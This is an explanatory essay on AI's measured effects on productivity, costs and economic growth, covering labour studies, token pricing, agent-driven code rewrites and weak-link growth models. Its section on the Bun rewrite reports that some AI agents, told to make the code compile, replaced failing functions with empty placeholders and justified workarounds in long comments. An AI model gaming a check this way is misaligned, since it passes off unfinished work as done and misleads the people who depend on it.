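Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked Denmark's unusually complete records of earnings and working hours to surveys of 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and journalism. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects.

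These records contain pay and hours but not output. If a teacher prepares lessons faster and uses the time to help a struggling pupil, neither figure reflects the extra help. The study is therefore better evidence about wages and jobs than about productivity, although a 3% time saving would not have changed output much.

Surveys of executives cover a wider range of businesses but depend on the executives' judgement. More than 80% of the firms in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive answers from executives at typical American firms, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The two surveys are compatible if only a minority of firms had gained noticeably.

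Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives perceived larger gains than could be measured. This resembles the developers' mistake in METR's first trial, but the executives may not be mistaken, because real gains can take time to appear in a company's figures. The gains they perceived came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. A new product may take a year or two to earn anything.

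Companies' public statements are even weaker evidence. *AI and Productivity (2026)*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though AI's effects are unclear in national data. Managers who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to tell shareholders that it is working. Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30% in two specific uses, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

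### Which results describe tools that people have replaced?

AI tools change so quickly that a careful study is often out of date when it appears. METR found a 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025, and now believes developers are faster with AI than they were then. The Danish surveys are older and mostly cover chatbots that answered questions, before agents could carry out long tasks by themselves.

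The same is true of *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025). They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, yet this had increased online code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of AI's code must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written. At He and colleagues' company, where AI later wrote nearly all the changes, the estimated gain was more than ten times as large.

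Demirer and colleagues provide the best comparison of old and new tools because they applied one method to all of them. Automatic completion increased commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

Releases grew much less than commits. Automatic completion alone increased commits by 36% on the researchers' more detailed estimate and releases by 10%, so over a quarter of the percentage gain reached users. With all the tools together, the increases were 180% and 30%, so only a sixth of the gain reached users. The newer tools increased releases more than the old ones did, but a smaller share of their gain reached users, as Amdahl's law predicts.

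Studies disagree about whether each new model brings a jump in output. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects they measured followed the dates of major model launches. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users at one company made no additional gain over coworkers without AI after any of three launches in late 2025 and early 2026. But by the last launch only 36 developers there still worked without AI, too few for a reliable comparison, and the study would have missed a better model that helped everyone at once. A shortage of people working without AI also ruined METR's second trial. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so researchers lose the comparison group they need to measure its effect.

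Findings about the work people do around AI, such as code review, may stay accurate longer than findings about AI's speed. A better model can write more code within days of its release, but a company has to decide for itself how much of that code people should read.

### Is AI visible in the productivity statistics?

At a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026, technology executives described major productivity gains from AI (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). However, Federal Reserve researchers Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears to be small so far.

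In the latest figures, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026 (2026)*, from Newsroom America, reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone. That is the growth a full year at the same pace would bring, and the actual rise over the three months was about 0.9%. The other three quarters must therefore have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

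Productivity growth of 2.1% is better than the roughly 1.5% of the 2010s, but well below the 3% that computers helped to bring about in the late 1990s. It also nearly matches the 2.0% a year that The Productivity Institute reports from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2025. Growth slowed from 3.0% in 2024, when far fewer people used AI at work, to 2.2% in 2025, according to preliminary figures in *US: Productivity and Costs*, from CME Group.

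Economists also try to remove the effect of the business cycle from productivity growth. Suppose a delivery company keeps all its drivers through a quiet year, when each delivers 80 parcels a day, and orders then recover so that each delivers 100. Output per hour has risen by 25%, but the company has no new technology and cannot expect the same rise next year. Statisticians can estimate and subtract the effect of changes in how hard firms use their workers and machines, as well as the effect of giving each worker more equipment.

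After both adjustments, less of the productivity growth can be attributed to AI. According to *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades (2026)*, in the International Business Times, Federal Reserve research attributes much of the recent improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Some of that investment is due to AI, because companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. A new data centre adds to the country's equipment even if its output is not yet being used productively.

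Carollo and colleagues rely mainly on timing. Productivity growth picked up before generative AI had spread far, so something else must have started it. This argument is strong for the start of the upturn but weaker for 2026, since the original cause may have faded while AI took its place. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, accepts that AI has contributed little so far but expects it to contribute more. Firms that are still reorganising may also look less productive than they are, as the J-curve predicts.

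The case that AI's effects are already visible rests on particular industries. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector (2026)*, also from the St. Louis bank, shows that since generative AI arrived, the information sector's productivity growth has been well above both its own earlier rate and that of other industries. The sector includes software publishers, who use AI heavily. But Carollo and colleagues note that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's growth may therefore come from selling AI, which would not show that AI has made the customers who buy it more productive.

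National accounts have no separate entry for AI, so government economists have estimated its effect by comparing industries. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity. The result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

A rough calculation suggests why national figures can't easily settle the dispute. If AI assisted 5% of all work hours and made those hours 30% more productive, it would raise output per hour by 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, less than the difference between growth in 2024 and in 2025. If only a sixth of the gain reached final output, as with the releases in Demirer and colleagues' study, the effect would be less than a tenth of a point a year, too small to detect in national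 statistics. AI's effect would stand out in those statistics only if people used it for much more of their work, or if much more of what it produces reached customers.

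## Are AI's own gains being used up before they reach users?

AI companies bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. They count the tokens a customer sends, the tokens in the answer, and any that the model produces while working towards the answer. The cost of a task is therefore

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

Suppose a task uses 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs $1. If the price per token falls tenfold but the task comes to need eight times as many tokens, it will cost 80 cents. The customer saves only 20%, even though the price per token fell 90%. Heavier web pages similarly used up part of the gain from faster phone connections, and AI may turn out to have its own version of Wirth's law.

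### The same ability costs far less

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), working with the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI released a model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, over 700 times less.

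Costs fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr suggested that prices may also be low partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

Some evidence comes from models that anyone can download and run, because companies competing to host the same model have little profit to give up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year for these models and 5.3-fold for all models. On a mathematics test the figures were 4.7 and 11.7, so competition probably explains much of the fall across all models on that test. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about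 a threefold fall each year to better methods. That part of the fall should last even if investors become less willing to fund losses.

The price of a token has fallen more slowly than the price of a given ability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or nearly threefold a year. Customers gain more than this because a small, cheap model can soon do what once took a large one, sometimes with fewer tokens. For example, Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million that December.

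Customers whose needs stay the same can therefore keep most of the gain, as long as they switch to the cheaper models.

### Why the bill can still rise

Many customers want the best model available, which has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each of three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If computing for AI becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the cost of the best answer rises tenfold. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the average cost across all models stayed roughly constant because newer models were better and produced more text, which used up the savings.

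Part of the growth comes from reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. Agents add more, because they work in many steps and the model normally reads the whole history again at each one. If every step adds k tokens to the history, then after n steps

tokens read = k × n(n+1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about 5 million over a hundred, which is 92 times as many. Providers reduce the cost by charging about a tenth of the usual price for text the model has recently read.

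In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used teams of AI agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents reread 72 billion tokens, read 5.9 billion new ones and wrote 690 million. Rereading made up 92% of the total and writing less than 1%. Much of the reading was to find mistakes, since at least two agents checked each piece of code that another had written.

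Few companies publish what they spend on AI, but at the software company that doubled its pull requests per developer, spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's own spending on AI coding as "soaring". Higher spending does not necessarily mean the gain has been lost. A company that spent ten times as much on AI and got twenty times as much useful work would get twice as much work per dollar. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that a given level of ability costs a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and argues that people will respond by spending more in total.

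### Waste or a better answer?

Extra tokens can be worth paying for when mistakes are expensive. In the opening example, they might be if a wrong answer takes $20 of a colleague's time to fix and the longer version of the task is wrong less often.

| | AI cost | Chance of a wrong answer | Average repair cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old price, 100,000 tokens | $1.00 | 40% | $8.00 | $9.00 |
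| New price, 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | 40% | $8.00 | $8.10 |
| New price, 800,000 tokens | $0.80 | 10% | $2.00 | $2.80 |

The extra 700,000 tokens cost 70 cents and save $6 of repairs. They would be worth buying if they reduced the chance of a mistake by more than 3.5 percentage points. If they reduced it by only one point, the customer would be paying 70 cents to save 20 cents, and it would be fair to call the extra tokens "bloat".

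Gundlach and colleagues found signs that higher spending bought better answers. When they held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores improved only about half as fast. Spending mattered much less on the mathematics and software tests. These are correlations, though, and adjusting for cost made no difference when the researchers looked only at the seven record-setting results on GPQA Diamond.

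Some use of tokens is plainly wasteful. GitHub reduced the cost of its AI code reviewer by changing how the agent searched through code, after new search tools had made its reviews worse. OpenAI engineers gave their coding agent one very long file of instructions, but got better results from a short guide that showed where to find things. Other waste is visible only in hindsight. Fabisevich (2026), in *The Cost Of Intelligence Isn’t Going Up, Your Expectations Are*, points out that GPT-5.5 on a medium setting did better than GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, while using far fewer tokens. Customers who had paid for the highest setting made a reasonable choice, because GPT-5.5 did not yet exist.

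A company could test whether extra tokens are useful or wasted by running the same tasks with several token budgets. People who did not know the budget would judge which results were good enough to use, and the company would record the time they spent checking and repairing them. If the smallest budget produced as many usable results for no more human work, the extra tokens in the larger budgets were wasted. Benchmarks measure only part of this because they usually leave out the human work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspected that the cost of finished, checked work was falling much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

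### Waiting for agents

Waiting time works the same way as cost. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs ten minutes to produce 60,000 tokens. If a new model is ten times as fast but writes eight times as many tokens, the user still waits eight minutes.

OpenAI regularly sees its coding agent work on a single task for more than six hours, often while the staff are asleep. Finishing an overnight task in three hours would be no better for them, since they would find the result in the morning either way. But if the agent misunderstood the request in the first ten minutes, the rest of the night's work is wasted.

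Running many agents at once can create new delays. Sumner had about 64 running at the busiest times, and a single slow search could tie up the shared disk for minutes. The useful measurement is the time from the request to a result that somebody accepts, including failed attempts. As with cost, a longer wait is worthwhile only if the result needs less repair than one from a quicker setting.

### Work that colleagues must repair

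AI can also save its user time by shifting work to other people. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a report in ten minutes instead of an hour, and three colleagues then each spend 20 minutes working out which parts are wrong. The colleagues spend an hour in total, so the company loses ten minutes overall, but a study that timed only the analyst would record a gain of 50 minutes.

This loss is hard to measure. Counts of reversed changes miss the mistakes that colleagues quietly correct, and surveys rely on people's unreliable estimates of their own time. A stronger study would randomly assign which tasks people do with AI, then measure the time everyone spends on each result until it is usable.

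Bun's agents produced work of this kind too. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner had also noticed long comments justifying workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours. The reviewing agents used extra tokens to do checking that colleagues would otherwise have done, although 19 known faults still got through, which the team had to fix later. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Rust removes certain checks from the finished program, and one of those checks contained a step the program needed.

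### Lean software becomes cheaper to write

AI may also help recover computing power that older software wastes. Programmers have long considered it a serious mistake to rewrite a working program from scratch, because it takes years and customers see little benefit. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to translate it. AI agents did it in 11 days, using about $165,000 of tokens at list prices.

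Bun's makers compared the last Zig version with a test release of the new one.

| Measurement | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests Bun's own web server handled per second | 169,600 | 177,700 |
| Time to build a website with one common tool | 13.62 seconds | 13.03 seconds |
| Size of the program on Linux | 88 MB | 70 MB |
| Memory in use after 2,000 builds in a row | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

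Speed improved by only 2% to 5%, unsurprisingly, since Zig was already fast. The large memory saving came from fixing a leak of about 3 MB per build, so people who ran Bun briefly would have gained much less. The team cut 18 MB from the Linux version, but only 6.8 MB of that came from the translation. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic owns Bun and sells the AI that did the work, though the measurements are specific enough for others to repeat.

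GitHub had more to gain because it started from a slower language. It moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the new version ran 3 to 6 times faster in GitHub's own tests, and 6 to 21 times faster when built directly into another program, an option that customers still had to switch on. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the rewrite took around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of lead engineer Stephen Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

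But Copilot's users will not see a sixfold improvement. This software passes messages between the user, the AI model and other tools, and the user probably spends most of the time waiting for the model. If a request takes 20 seconds and the rewritten part takes one second of that, making that part six times faster saves 0.8 seconds, or about 4%. Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun, started 53 milliseconds sooner after the change, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed".

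Both projects were well suited to AI. Engineer's Codex explains that agents can use the old program as an exact specification for the new one, although they can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks, which worked regardless of the program's language. Many older business programs have nothing comparable. AI is also not always necessary. Microsoft engineers found that the TypeScript compiler could run ten times faster in the language Go, so they began moving it two years before the new version's release, when AI models were much weaker. They wrote the first parts by hand and used an ordinary translation program for much of the rest.

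More expensive memory chips would give developers another reason to economise, but the two rewrites had other stated motives. Sumner wanted fewer crashes and memory faults, and GitHub wanted software that other programs could run inside themselves. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, stresses that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. But agents also make new features cheaper to write, and most developers will probably use the savings to add more of them, as they did when processors got faster.

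## Can a few slow tasks hold back an economy with very capable AI?

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Charles Jones estimated that if AI made software free and unlimited, the country would become only about 2% richer. People would still have to grow food, build houses and look after patients.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a routine calculation in science and statistics. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Speeding up the calculation 100 million times does not speed up those decisions, which are the weak links in the process. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Taylor, 2026) traces the idea of weak links to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal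 whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that it could accelerate economic growth. The weak links affect how soon that happens.

### A formula for weak links

Suppose an economy needs several tasks, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each that it produces. Economists often combine them into total output like this:

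Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Each α is the weight of a task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below one, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as its output grows. The other terms keep total output finite. If σ were one or more, an unlimited amount of any single task would make total output unlimited.

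We can measure every task relative to today, so that each Y starts at 1. In a competitive economy, each weight is then the task's share of national income. Now let AI multiply the output of some tasks by x, while everything else stays the same. If those tasks have a combined income share of s, then

Y = (s × x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s))^(σ/(σ−1))

As x grows without limit, the first term vanishes and leaves

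greatest possible output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, both powers equal −1, and output is 1/((1−s) + s/x). This is Amdahl's law with share of income in place of share of time. For software, output is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, which matches Jones's 2% gain.

The table shows how many times larger the economy could become if AI supplied unlimited amounts of some tasks.

| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
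|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% (roughly, all mental work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

The result for software is small in every column, so Jones's example does not depend much on σ, but the results for more general AI do. If AI took over tasks that earn half of all income, the economy could grow by a fifth or become 16 times larger, depending on σ, which economists cannot measure precisely.

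When σ is low, most of the possible gain comes early. At σ = 0.3, doubling the amount of mental work would raise output by 14%, and an infinite amount would raise it by 19%. Progress from very good AI to extraordinary AI would hardly raise national income unless the AI could also do new kinds of tasks.

These calculations assume that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else, but many of them would move to the tasks that remain. Suppose mental work, physical work and capital each earn a third of income, and everyone who did mental work moves to physical work and does it as well as the people already there. The amount of physical work doubles, and at σ = 0.3 the gain rises from 19% to 48%. Retraining would take time and few people would be equally good at both, so the true gain would probably lie between these figures.

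### What is the evidence that σ is low?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use σ = 0.3 and give two kinds of evidence for it. The first comes from many studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines and buildings. One review argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and two other papers found values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits on σ because firms hand whole tasks over to machines when wages rise, which makes replacement look easier than it would be if the division of tasks stayed fixed.

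The second is the share of income that goes to businesses' computers. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power multiplied. If firms could easily substitute cheap computing for other inputs, they would have shifted more and more of their spending to it. The rise in the 1990s is harder to explain, because computers were getting cheaper then too. Computers may also have been taking over new tasks quickly, which would explain the rise, but then the share reflects two effects and is an imprecise guide to σ.

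Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort in software development, which also suggests a low σ. On balance, σ was probably below 0.5 for the economy of the past few decades. Better AI would mainly raise s, the share of work that AI can do, and would not necessarily change σ. Most of the disagreement is about s.

### How much past growth came from automation?

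To find out how much machines had contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti modelled the economy as a fixed set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever cost the firm less. A firm switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first but gains later because machines improve faster than people. They doubt that a college graduate today is much better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate of 1950 was.

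This gives an equation for growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

The baseline covers improvements in people's own abilities and everything else that raises productivity. The lead is how much faster machines improve each year at the tasks they do. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1% a year, capital's share was 35%, and the lead was at least 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the actual growth rate, about 1.2%.

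The calculation requires data on which tasks machines took over and when, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool, to list tasks that had been essential in an industry since 1950. It listed a hundred for car-making. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

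Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. At σ = 0.1 the loss falls to 57%. At σ = 0.5 it rises to 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method would no longer give a useful answer.

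The headline estimate has also changed between versions. A January draft put the loss at "essentially all" growth. The summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation, perhaps by a different definition. The 87% figure comes from the March version. In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to check how consistent its answers are.

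The precise percentage is therefore unreliable, but the mechanism is plausible. In this account, making machines better at tasks they already did added little to growth compared with giving them new tasks. This helps explain why faster computers did so little for people whose other work stayed the same. It also means AI could raise growth substantially if it took over new tasks faster than earlier machines did.

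### Two simulations of the future

The forecasts in the same paper add a feedback loop. Output funds research that improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again.

In the slow simulation, AI continues the record of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. (The January draft had 19% for 2060, and was also the source of the 4% for 2040 that Coey criticised.)

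The fast simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 in the March version and reaches 13% in Jones's May slides. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. No real economy can have infinite income, and Taylor points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. The result is better read as meaning that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model limited it.

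The difference between the two comes down to the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

loop strength = (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth rate of total output

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year and total output growing by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a loop strength of about 1, or 0.95 on a more exact calculation. The computer industry's rate of about 4% gives a loop strength of 2. Growth accelerates until it explodes if the loop strength is above 1, and eventually levels off if it is below 1. In the slow simulation, growth would level off at 19% a year, after a very long time.

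The slow simulation is thus close to the dividing line. If σ were 0.5 and the other figures stayed the same, the loop strength would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode in that simulation too. Under this model, growth could therefore stay slow for the next few decades and still explode later.

Jones and Tonetti also tested the effect of having a last few tasks that people must always do. In the slow simulation, these tasks make no visible difference to income for 75 years. In the fast one, they matter well before 2060, because growth would otherwise explode by then. If 5% of tasks could never be automated and σ = 0.3, unlimited output of the other 95% would make the economy 3.6 times larger (see the table above). Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks.

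Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. The faster simulation starts in 2020, with growth already at 4.2% a year. American output per hour grew by 2.1% over the latest year, so the economy is not on that path yet. If AI moved it onto that path later, the explosion would come after 2060.

### Would AI work on the weak links itself?

Coey does not dispute the account of the past, but lists several ways AI could break the pattern. One is that companies direct research towards whatever limits them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every new idea improves machines a little at all the tasks they can do. In practice, a hospital with cheap diagnosis but too few nurses would pay a great deal for a machine that could help with nursing, so inventors would work on building one.

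This is a gap in the model, but inventors have always been able to make money by relieving shortages, and the estimated 1.7% a year already includes their efforts. AI would change the forecast only if it made directed research more successful than it used to be. Coey suggests that it might, by helping scientists combine earlier work and search through possible explanations more efficiently.

Another suggestion is to treat AI as a supply of digital workers. The slow growth of the human workforce holds back the model's economy, but companies can add digital workers by buying more computers. This would help enormously with tasks that digital workers can do, but it would help with other tasks, such as lifting a patient, mainly by freeing people to do them.

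Coey also questions the model's assumption that people and machines never work on a task together. Under that assumption, a better computer makes workers more valuable but no better at their own tasks. But people who use AI to understand a colleague's code before approving it are doing a weak-link task faster. If that is common, AI can speed up the weak links well before it takes them over.

The most ambitious of these arguments is that AI will improve itself. Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas alike, so their model cannot represent AI research that produces better AI researchers. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a forecast that automated AI engineers would themselves solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". Whether they could depends partly on how much of research AI can speed up.

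### Research has weak links too

An economist who wants to study American census records has to think of a question, get approval from the Census Bureau, work at a secure data centre, write code and have the results cleared for release. AI could write the code in minutes, but the approvals would take as long as before. A team designing a cancer drug has to test it on cells, then animals, then people.

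Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses examples like these in a model of research with weak links. In the model, the speed of progress depends on what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit progress. Jones uses the model to address a question from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about how much being smarter helps with a task.

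Its first result is that a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines, including AI, and they become 10% better, progress speeds up by about 2%. As the machines improve further, the laboratory needs to spend a smaller share of its budget on them, so the next improvement helps less. When AI learns to do more tasks, that share rises, and so does the benefit of better AI.

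Large gains are still possible, partly because a laboratory can move its money to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose it spreads its budget evenly over many tasks, σ is 0.5, and AI becomes able to do half of the tasks for free. By the formula for the whole economy, the rate of progress would double if spending on the other half stayed the same. But the laboratory can now spend twice as much on that half, which doubles the rate again, so research runs four times as fast. With σ at 0.3, it would run 2.7 times as fast.

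This assumes that the laboratory can hire more people for the remaining work at the same wages. Benjamin Jones considers fixed wages and prices a reasonable starting assumption, because research and development is only about 3% of the economy, but adds that they could shift if AI changed many industries at once. Wages would also rise if every laboratory wanted the same few specialists. More money cannot shorten a step that takes a fixed time, such as waiting two years to see whether a drug's benefits last.

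The model implies that AI's effect will differ greatly between fields. Where people do nearly all of the work on a computer, AI may eventually do almost every task, and progress could become many times faster. AI research is mostly of that kind, although its experiments need a lot of computing time, which could become a weak link. To help other fields, faster AI research would have to produce machines that speed up the weak links there, and people would have to build, test and install those machines.

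### A disagreement about robots

After hearing Charles Jones speak in 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey replied on the blog Bayesian Investor that he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast simulation. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to do for several more decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

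The argument is that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of this change. AI has been rapidly catching up with people on tests of mental work, and McCluskey expects the same for physical work because robots now mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering.

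McCluskey accepts Jones and Tonetti's model and thinks it would predict very fast growth under his assumptions. He adds that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That goes too far, because he also expects shortages of other things, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030, and σ would determine how much those shortages held back the rest of the economy. But energy supply can grow much faster than the human population, so an economy limited by energy could probably grow faster than one limited by human labour.

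McCluskey is predicting a sharp break from the past. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% by 2030, a rough calculation suggests machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 20 times the share they took over in a typical year since 1950. That would be unprecedented, but the historical rate is weak evidence of how quickly a machine that could learn any task would take over, since no such machine has existed.

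Jones gives two counterexamples. Self-driving cars completed a desert course in 2005, but more than 20 years later most cars still have human drivers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Reading scans was only part of their job, and cheaper scan-reading made the rest more valuable. Both cases involve AI built for a particular purpose, so they are stronger evidence against predictions of quick success in general than against McCluskey's claim about general-purpose robots.

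For McCluskey to be right, robots would soon have to do physical jobs reliably in places they had never seen before, for less than a person's wage. Firms hand over a task only when the machine is cheaper, so an impressive demonstration would not be enough. For Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation to be right, people would have to remain essential for tasks that AI's makers are trying hard to automate, and the pace at which machines take over those tasks would have to rise only gradually.

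Computers' share of national income could be an early sign of how quickly AI is taking over tasks. In the model, the share falls when computing gets cheaper and rises when computers take on new tasks. If it rose well above its peak of 4.3% and stayed there, AI would probably be taking over tasks faster than computers had since 2000. A brief rise would be less informative, because firms in an investment boom may pay high prices for computing that turns out to be of little use.

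## Will AI remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies?

A machine that can do a task changes the economy only after people start using it. Most of the gain from electric motors came decades late because owners first had to rebuild their factories. Some people expect AI to spread faster because they think it will do much of the rebuilding itself. Others expect it to spread slowly because they think most of the obstacles lie in laws, habits and organisations, which do not change just because AI improves.

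### The case for a slow spread

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from research to impact into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model behind a chatbot. In the innovation stage, companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms adopt the products, and diffusion follows as workplaces, norms and laws adjust.

Later stages also feed back into earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use a product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have taken about 20 years to develop, because each round of improvement depends on careful trials on real roads.

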